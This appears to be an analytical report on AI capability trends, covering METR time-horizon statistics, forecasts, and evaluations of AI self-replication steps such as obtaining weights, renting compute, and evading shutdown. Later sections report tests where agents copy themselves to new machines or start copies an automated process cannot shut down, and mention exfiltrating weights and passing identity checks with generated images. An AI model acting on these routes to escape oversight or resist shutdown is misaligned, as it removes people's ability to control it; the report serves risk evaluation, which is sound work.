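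Hamilton had been more cautious because METR's data do not separate the time a task takes from its difficulty. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall than METR's logistic curve, with each fitting better for seven models. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Hamilton estimated that using very rare failures to choose between the curves would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

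### What the curve leaves open

Differences between tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half, and its hazard is constant on both kinds. Its average success rate is 73% on 15-minute tasks and 45% on one-hour tasks. Someone who assumed that all tasks had the same constant hazard would extrapolate from 73% to only 28% at one hour. The actual drop is smaller because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

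Zhao proved in November 2026 that this problem affects all curves of the kind METR fits. Any such curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, given a suitable spread of difficulty. More generally, within the family of models Zhao considers, every value of k from β upwards can produce exactly the same curve. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply, and more data on the average success rate at each length could not show which is correct.

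A simulation by Zhao shows how misleading the Weibull fits could be. The simulated results had a constant hazard on every task but large differences between tasks. A single Weibull curve fitted to them had a k of 0.53, which someone could easily mistake for a strongly falling hazard.

Repeated runs provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. If an agent has a slope of 0.8, two runs on tasks at its 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if k were 0.8, 36% if k were 1, and 43% if k were 2. METR's rough thirds for GPT-5 gave about 42%, close to the figure for k = 2.

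Zhao's estimates from the full data agree with this. They are estimates of 1/k, so values below 1 mean a rising hazard. In the main analyses, no model in either of METR's data releases had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, all five of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 1, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five strong models with enough data for that comparison.

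The results depend on several assumptions, which Zhao sets out:

- Runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account.
- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.
- The average success curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to repeat or exclude do not favour particular outcomes.

Errors in the human times could also affect the result. When Zhao limited the newer release to tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 1. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore fairly weak, and the case for a falling hazard has lost most of its support.

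Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. An agent's errors might compound as it works, or the difficulty of tasks for AI might grow faster than the time they take people. METR runs each task at only one length, so its data can't separate the two. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer portions of the same task.

### How quickly a single task can change

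Whatever its cause, k gives an estimate of how fast success on one task rises as models improve. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a task is exp(−z(t/s)^k), where z describes how hard the task is for its length and s grows with the agent's ability. If a better agent has a larger s but the same z and k, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 4.45/k doublings of the horizon, compared with 6.3/β for the average over many tasks.

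The table applies these formulas to Zhao's estimates from the newer data release, using all pairs of runs.

| Model | 1/k (95% interval) | Doublings for one task | Doublings for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 (0.27–0.76) | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 (0.21–0.56) | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 (0.20–0.99) | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 (0.29–0.93) | 2.4 | 10.5 |

On these figures, a single task goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding about four or five times as fast as the average. If the hazard were constant, a single task would take about 4.5 doublings to make that change, still much faster than the average. Real tasks will vary more than the formula predicts, since a new model may be unusually good at one task and no better at another.

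The average is also a poor guide to when a particular task will become feasible. By Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty, a two-hour task that is one standard deviation easier than average is about as hard as an ordinary 26-minute task, and one that is one standard deviation harder is about as hard as an ordinary task of more than nine hours. The horizon has to double about four and a half times to cover that gap. Even if the true spread is smaller, as Barry suspects, two tasks of the same length could become feasible several model releases apart.

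The average success rate can therefore rise gradually even if success on the one task that matters for a danger rises abruptly. While that task goes from 10% to 90%, the average for tasks of the same length might rise by only 20 or 30 percentage points, as it would over any other two doublings near the middle of the curve. A developer worried about a specific task needs to run it or close variants many times on each new model, because the first occasional successes could come only one or two doublings before reliable ones, if the estimates above are right.

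## How the time-horizon results moved from 2023 to 2026

If success on a task goes from rare to reliable over two doublings of the time horizon, a developer's warning time depends on how long each doubling takes. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months. By November 2026 the estimate was about three and a half months. The pace has clearly picked up, although some of the difference comes from the tasks and models used for each estimate.

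### From four minutes to a working week

METR used its original task suite, 1.0, until the end of 2025 and moved to the enlarged suite, 1.1, in January 2026. It published time horizons from both, so readers can track the most capable models and see how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, suite 1.0 | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 |
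|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
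| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h (5.3–66) |

Only the last row includes the March 2026 correction to METR's fitting method. Before the correction, METR's estimate of the time horizon for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours.

Some models' estimated time horizons changed substantially when METR revised its task suite. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly where a description was confusing, an agent could cheat, or the scoring had errors. It also switched to different software for running the tests, but attributes only a small share of the changes in the estimates to the switch.

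In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and, on the same day, warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos's position on the chart therefore probably reflects the suite's limit as much as the model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart for that suite ends there.

Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of it from the news site The Information. According to that account, METR added tasks far longer than any in the old suite, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the frontier horizon has doubled slightly more than nine times since GPT-4.

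### Doubling times and the length of a transition

The estimated doubling time depends on the years covered. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and they suspected that the trend had already sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR recalculated the long-run figure, using suite 1.1 where it could and the old readings for models before 2023, and got 196 days, the same as with suite 1.0 alone. For models since 2023, the new suite gave a shorter doubling time, 131 days instead of 165. The Information's figure from the November update is 3.6 months.

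With a slope of 0.8, the time horizon has to double five times for success on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 20% to 80%, and about eight times for it to rise from 10% to 90%. The table converts these doublings into months.

| Models covered | Suite | Doubling time | 20% to 80% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 1.0 | 7 months | 35 months | 55 months |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days (129–211) | 27 months | 43 months |
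| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 21 months | 34 months |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 15 months | 23 months |
| November 2026 update | longer tasks | 3.6 months | 18 months | 29 months |

At the old pace, models would take nearly three years to go from passing 20% of eight-hour tasks to passing 80% of them, but at the November pace they would take a year and a half. A developer would still release several models in that time, so the average success rate gives some warning.

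A developer tracking a single task has much less time. Based on estimates from repeated runs, success on one task rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 1.6 to 2.4 doublings of the time horizon. That took 11 to 17 months at the old pace and takes six to nine months now. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a developer testing each new model on the task might get two or three results between occasional and reliable success, or one if it skipped a release.

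### A check against the AI Security Institute's tasks

AISI tests models on its own software tasks, and its experts estimated how long each would take a person. Its results are therefore a partly independent check on the pace of improvement METR measured. The models' success rate on tasks estimated to take an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

With a slope of 0.8, the time horizon must double 4.6 times for the success rate to rise from 5% to 40%. Over about 20 months, that is a doubling every 4.4 months or faster, close to METR's 131 days for the same period. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the success rate would have risen only to about 20%.

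METR's horizons also come close to predicting AISI's two success rates. If AISI's tasks are on average about as hard as a two-and-a-half-hour task in METR's suite, the logistic formula gives success rates of 5% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 46% for o3.

The data are too rough to support such a close match, because AISI gives only approximate dates and the slope comes from METR's tasks. A slope of 0.6 would put the doubling time at 3.3 months, and a slope of 1 at 5.5 months. Still, all of these estimates are shorter than seven months, so the faster pace since 2023 doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks.

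Progress on cybersecurity looks slower in the same report. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months and describes that as an upper bound.

Another of its cyber results suggests the true doubling time is shorter. Success on apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. With an eight-month doubling time and a slope of 0.8, 20 months of progress would have raised it from 10% to only about 31%. Either the horizon for cyber tasks grew faster than that, or success falls more steeply with task length on these tasks than in METR's suite.

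### Whether progress came in steps

Most gains between successive record-holders in 2025 were small. tdo lists the horizons METR had published by August 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. These increases of 20% and 25% are too small to distinguish from the variation that a change in testing software can produce. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with its old and new testing software, the horizons were 122 and 164 minutes, a difference of 34%.

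The larger gains depend heavily on the suite. On suite 1.0, Opus 4.5's horizon was slightly more than twice GPT-5's, which looked like a leap. On suite 1.1, it was only 50% longer, while the gain from o3 to GPT-5 grew from 47% to 77%. With the new tasks, part of the apparent leap shifted to an earlier release, even though the models were the same.

The same progress looks modest in raw scores. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (2025), one commenter pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 70% and 75% across all METR's tasks. That is a gain of nine percentage points in a year of record investment, while the horizon chart shows that the length of task models could complete tripled.

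Opus 4.6 is the strongest candidate for a recent sudden jump. Its time horizon was more than double that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A 131-day doubling time would predict a gain of about 50% over that period. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November pace, and it contains much of the interval for Opus 4.5.

It is fairly safe to say that Opus 4.6 is the better of the two models, even though their intervals overlap. METR's intervals include how results might change with a completely different set of tasks, and a harder set would lower both models' horizons together. It is unclear how much better Opus 4.6 is, especially as its horizon falls to about seven hours without the public tasks.

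The clearest change of pace came earlier, between May 2024 and February 2025. On suite 1.1, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have nearly the same horizon, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was still at about four minutes in March 2024. GPT-4o reached about five minutes in May 2024. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, with a confidence interval well above GPT-4o's. Task difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes, but this doesn't explain the rise, because METR's published horizons closely follow estimated ability.

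Even that was a fast climb over several releases rather than a single jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted no very large jumps in progress that year, although developers had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure on tasks.

Gaps in the measurements can create steps too, because leaving out an intermediate model makes two moderate gains look like one large one. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. After adding Mythos, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

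### Steady or accelerating growth

The doubling time is 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. An accelerating trend would produce this decline, but so would a steady trend with one slow year, because a count from 2024 starts at the end of that year.

The seven suite 1.1 readings in the table of horizons can't establish whether the horizon grew steadily or stayed flat and then grew faster. A least-squares line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of 4.3 months and passes through all seven confidence intervals. A curve that stays at 3.6 minutes until March 2024 and then doubles every 2.9 months also passes through all seven. By September 2026 the steady line reaches a little under 30 hours and the other curve about 80. The horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra falls between them, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

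Moss made this comparison more formally in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Four reasonable models of progress fitted the suite 1.1 results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Starting from 40 hours, two years of growth would bring the horizon to about 11 working weeks at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or to about two working years at one doubling every 3.6 months.

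METR fits a steady exponential to its time-horizon results. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. That counts against extreme acceleration before 2025, but the test predates the faster growth since then. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because fitting such a curve to only its early part gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

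Those who see acceleration disagree about whether it will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then make up a sizable share of spending on computing. Presumably developers can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it is a small part of the total.

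The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR published in January for models since 2023. It is longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. The horizon results thus support a faster pace than in 2019 to 2023, but give little reason to think the doubling time is still shrinking.

Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score and gives stronger evidence of recent acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

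Readers cannot check part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The November doubling time shows no comparable change, though it could hide one if it averages over several years.

### Too few tasks and uncertain human times

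*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic complaint that suite 1.0 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models' horizons fell in 2025. Solving one or two more of these tasks could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The task topics were also public, and many of the tasks were machine learning or cybersecurity problems, which developers were already training their models to solve.

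Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon. The model passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours. Those failures helped keep its horizon to about an hour. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on these.

The post also argued that fitting a logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied with a crude straight-line fit, which also produced one. The employee's explanation was that the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of length and models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and got wider intervals but much the same trend.

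These replies address the complaint about the curve but not the one about training. If developers concentrate on the kinds of tasks METR uses, horizons could grow faster than ability at other work. AISI's results make it unlikely that models merely learned METR's tasks, but they can't rule out this broader worry because AISI, like METR, tests software and cybersecurity skills.

The human times are another weak point, because METR relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters by treating each task's length as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

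The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the ratios between models stay the same. Such an error does change the date on which a model crosses a fixed horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, so a developer whose red line is a particular horizon could date the crossing that much too early or too late, even if it has measured the pace perfectly.

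An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time as well. One plausible case is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, because skilled people finish sooner. If this halved the recorded length of 12-hour tasks but left four-minute tasks unchanged, the increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would include about one more doubling than METR counted, and the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter.

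### The end of the old suite

Suite 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the estimates stayed more precise for only one model release. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on suite 1.0 and 2.3 times on suite 1.1. For Opus 4.6, it was 5.5 times. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the suite, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. When a model fails so few tasks, the results give a rough lower bound on its horizon but almost no upper bound.

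Longer tasks put off the problem, but Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. Splitting the work among several people often speeds up a month-long project, but it doesn't help with fixing one small bug. METR excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But many large software projects may be closer to a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each.

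This could produce a real threshold. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning pieces of the work and others completing them. Their time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large class of software.

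One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, rather than how long one person would. Projects that divide easily would then count as shorter, so a model's time horizon would grow less if it had only learned to coordinate copies of itself.

### How badly forecasters judged the pace

Some forecasts for 2025 were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. By ryan_greenblatt's estimate, the doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up by much less than those arguments implied.

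The scenario *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential trend that, according to a commenter on tdo's post, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The longest 80% horizon for 2025 in the earlier table is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes, almost three doublings short of that.

The 2026 forecast erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent faster growth continued. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

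By the time METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, half of the growth Cotra had expected for the year, measured in doublings, had already happened. On 5 March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

The one-working-week horizon reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. A 12-hour horizon in February that doubled every four months would have passed 24 hours in June, about half a year earlier than forecast in January.

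## Results on the component tasks of self-replication

The component tasks of self-replication are more closely tied to a particular danger than long software tasks, which measure general ability. The best models' success rate on the component tasks rose from almost zero in early 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, about as fast as on AISI's software tasks. But evaluators have published far fewer results for the component tasks, and some scoring methods make the rise look steeper than it was.

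### Why evaluators test the steps

AISI chose its RepliBench tests with a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. AISI started with the scenario of a model copying itself across the internet and worked back to the four abilities the model would need, from obtaining its weights to keeping access to new machines. It then split these abilities into 20 task families small enough to test. AISI lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

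Low scores on the component tasks are more informative than high ones, because an agent can't replicate itself more often than it completes the hardest necessary step. If it gets a copy running on a new machine in 46% of runs, it will replicate itself in at most 46%.

High scores on the separate steps do not guarantee that an agent can complete the full sequence. Suppose an agent succeeds at the four steps in 80%, 84%, 46% and 70% of runs. The failure rates add up to 120%, so every attempt at the full sequence could include at least one failure. Even perfect scores would leave some doubt, because the agent starts each separate test with a clean setup, but in a real sequence it must continue from whatever state it left after the previous step.

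A low score on one step shows that an agent can't self-replicate only if the agent has no way around that step. ARC Evals left stealing the weights out of its 2023 definition, since someone else might already have leaked or stolen them. This step hardly matters for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An agent that fails a bank's identity check might manage with cryptocurrency or a human accomplice. A low score is also weak evidence if the test is harder than the real step, or if the agent didn't really try.

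### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, describes the ARC Evals pilot of 2023 in detail. Four agents, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using Claude, attempted each of 12 tasks once. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small model so that it could handle longer texts. A person marked each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete. Supervisors overrode refusals because the team wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

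The agents finished only the easiest tasks. On harder ones, they often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something went wrong partway through. The team considered the tasks the agents failed much easier than replicating in the real world, and concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate.

The team picked tasks with different obstacles so that no single new ability would raise all the scores at once. An average over such tasks will therefore tend to rise gradually even if the dangerous ability arrives suddenly. The team knew of no evidence that results of this kind improve continuously as models get larger.

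The pilot already contained one sign of larger jumps. ARC Evals reported that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the 12 tasks than an early version did. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and harmless, not to do better on these tasks. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

Google ran similar tests on its first Gemini models and reported in *Gemini* (2023) that agents using the Pro and Ultra versions were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. In 2024 Google DeepMind published self-proliferation tests that also estimated how much human help a model would still need. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), these tests included starting a machine on Google's cloud service, installing an open model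 there and setting up a simple web-browsing agent, and Gemini 1.0 could complete only a few of the key tasks.

Estimating how much help an agent needs can reveal progress that counting successes misses, because an agent that fails at the first obstacle and one that fails at the last both score zero. If successive models need less help, evaluators can see them approaching success before any of them succeeds.

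### RepliBench and best-of-ten scoring

AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 with results for seven models. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when tested on the hardest variants of the tasks.

These are best-of-ten scores (pass@10), the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^10.

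| Success rate on one attempt | Best-of-ten score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

An agent that fails 14 of 15 attempts can thus reach a best-of-ten score of 50%. AISI concluded that the latest models could reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks. That may be true, but the count of 15 families is weak evidence for it, because an agent can fail most of its attempts at a family that counts towards the 15.

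Best-of-ten scoring also makes improvement look earlier and steeper. Suppose the success rate on a single task rises from 10% to 90% over two doublings of the time horizon, roughly what METR's repeated runs suggest. The best-of-ten score would rise from 10% to 90% in about one and a half doublings. It would also reach 50% about 1.2 doublings earlier than the single-run rate, which is about five months at the pace METR measured for models since 2023.

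The effect is smaller if repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and on each of the rest it either succeeded every time or failed every time. If it had an even chance on each mixed task and an average success rate of 50% overall, its best-of-ten score would be about 67%, rather than the 99.9% in the table. The score would be somewhat higher if GPT-5 had a small chance of success on some of the tasks it failed every time.

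Whether ten attempts are realistic depends on the step. An agent trying to rent a computer can probably try again after a mistake, so best-of-ten is a reasonable measure of the danger. But an agent trying to take its weights out of a company's data centre might set off an alarm on the first attempt, so the success rate on a single attempt is a better measure for that step.

### AISI's trend from 2023 to 2025

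AISI's trends report tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. It averages success over ten attempts, so its percentages cannot be compared with the earlier best-of-ten scores. It reports that the strongest model of early 2023 averaged less than 5%, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

Log-odds of success increased by at least 3.3, or about 1.5 a year if the rise took 27 months. They rose at about the same pace on AISI's software tasks that take a person an hour or more. This suggests that the same general improvement raised both scores, which would make sense because many steps of self-replication are ordinary computer administration.

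The true rise may have been somewhat faster. For some models from before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which could make early models look better than they were. AISI also thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, because it doesn't always build a special scaffold for each test or give the model as much computing time as it could use.

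The steps did not advance together. AISI gives these top scores for the third quarter of 2025:

| Step | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Running on new machines | 46% |
| Keeping access to them | 70% |

In April 2025, AISI found that models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces and were already good at renting suitable computers and making cryptocurrency payments. They had more trouble getting weights out past realistic security and setting up a robust copy of an agent from scratch. AISI describes models as weak at both later steps, running on new machines and keeping access to them, but they were much further behind at running on new machines. The four top scores may come from different models, in which case no single model achieved them all.

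One task suggests that success on a single step could rise suddenly. In April 2025 every model failed a test that required passing a simple identity check with generated images. AISI expected much better results from later models because image generation had improved since its tests. If one new ability took this task family from 0% to 100%, the average over all 20 families would rise by only five percentage points. AISI's 11-family trend might not show the jump, because the areas AISI lists for it do not include making money, where it had placed the identity check.

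### Tests that start with access to the target machine

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested a narrower part of the process and recorded far more successes. They gave 32 systems ten attempts each at copying themselves to a new container, an isolated environment that works much like a separate computer. Each system received valid login details for the container. To succeed, it had to transfer its own weights and software, install whatever was missing, and start a copy that answered a greeting. The folder it had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model, but the system had to find them and work out how to use them.

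Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The highest success rate was 70%, reached by both Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 (123 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-32B (about 33 billion). Pan and colleagues think earlier evaluators used scaffolds that failed to bring out what models could do. That may partly explain the difference, but their agents also didn't have to overcome some of the hardest obstacles in RepliBench, such as getting weights past security.

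Models from the same family differ in fewer ways than models from different developers. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 30% of attempts and the 32-billion-parameter model in 70%. But each model had only ten attempts, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 11–60% and 40–89%, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

Among three of Meta's Llama models, size made a much larger difference than version, although the gap in size was also very large. Pan and colleagues scored each system by the average number of milestones it reached out of four. Llama 3.3 70B reached 32% more than Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size but five months older. Llama 3.3 70B also reached 371% more than Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama 3.1 70B reached about 3.6 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

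Pan and colleagues also report that self-replication emerged only in models scoring above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. A gradual rise in success rates would also look like a sharp threshold here, because a system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Weaker models could therefore have a small ability to self-replicate that the test often misses. Across the systems, LiveBench scores had a correlation of 0.69 with success rates, so they account for roughly half the variation.

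A later test found large differences between the stages of one task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model variants on keeping a service running while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. Nobody told the agents to replicate, but to finish the task, an agent had to start a separate copy that the shutdowns would not affect.

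| Milestone | Average success | Variants at 100% | Variants at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether copies were shutting down | 90% | 18 | 1 |
| Deciding to respond | 89% | 18 | 1 |
| Starting at least one more copy | 62% | 6 | 3 |
| Moving to a separate copy | 12% | 0 | 14 |

The average over all four milestones is 63%, although only 12% of attempts succeeded. The early milestones raised the average but no longer separated most of the models. Some of the failures at the end may also reflect a choice of strategy rather than inability, since many agents kept adding copies that the automated process then shut down.

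Larger Qwen2.5 models also did better on Liu and colleagues' third milestone, scoring 0% with 7 billion parameters, 10% with 32 billion and 80% with 72 billion. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model was one of the two most successful in the Fudan test, so a model's apparent position on the curve depends heavily on the task. Newer versions didn't always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the final milestone in 70% of attempts without extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

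These differences make it hard to combine studies into one verdict. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed RepliBench and the Fudan study in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They counted the Fudan results as weak evidence that models can self-replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, and under their rules they use that label when such findings conflict.

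The Fudan study and RepliBench conflict less than the label suggests, because the Fudan study tested one part of the process with access already granted, while RepliBench covered many more obstacles. A model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail parts of RepliBench. Uuk and colleagues note that neither study shows sustained replication without human help across a realistic series of obstacles, and that their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

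### What shape the rise had

No component test has followed many models over a long period with published figures for each. ARC Evals tested four agents in 2023 on tasks that later studies didn't reuse. RepliBench began with seven models. Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, mostly to compare model sizes and families, and the models were released within about nine months of each other. Only AISI's trend covers more than two years. Its chart includes models from the middle of the rise, but AISI doesn't name them and gives figures in the text only for the start and end.

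Many curves fit two data points. If the best score was 5% in March 2023 and 60% in June 2025, a logistic curve through both points gives 22% at the midpoint, while a straight line gives about 32%. A series of sudden jumps could produce either figure. Extending the curves would not quickly show which is right, because by February 2027 the line would reach 100% and the logistic curve about 94%.

The intermediate points on AISI's chart are of limited help in judging whether there is a sharp threshold. With 11 families and ten attempts at each, random variation between attempts adds an error of at most about five percentage points, if each family counts as one task. The chart could therefore be accurate for those families. But each family makes up 9% of the average, and success on a single task can change within a release or two, so the shape of the curve mostly depends on when those 11 families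 became feasible.

A different choice of task families could give a different shape. If success rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, AISI's formula gives a standard error of about 11 points for the average, which is as large as the difference between the logistic curve and the straight line at the halfway date.

AISI's charts also track the best score so far, which can never fall. This adds a small upward bias, because the record tends to go to a model whose score was raised by luck. If five equally capable models each had a random error of five points, the best score would be about six points too high on average. An evaluator who tests more models each year will therefore record some progress even if the models don't improve.

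The latest scores in AISI's trends report are from the third quarter of 2025, so they leave out the much stronger models of 2026. METR's results allow a rough guess at progress since then. The time horizon grew from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to about a working week by November 2026, or three and a half doublings. If success on the component tasks rises with a slope of 0.8, the top score for running on new machines would have gone from 46% to about 85%, and scores on the other steps would be near their maximum. The tests would then no longer separate the best models, and a high score would not show whether a model could complete every step in one run. Researchers have begun to test that directly, as in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

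## End-to-end replication tests and the multiplication of stage success rates

An end-to-end test counts a run as a success only if it ends with a working copy, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step.

Suppose self-replication takes five steps, and success on each is independent of success on the others. An agent that passes each step 50% of the time completes all five in about 3% of runs (0.5⁵). If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it completes all five in about 59% of runs.

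| Success on each step | Five steps in a row | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
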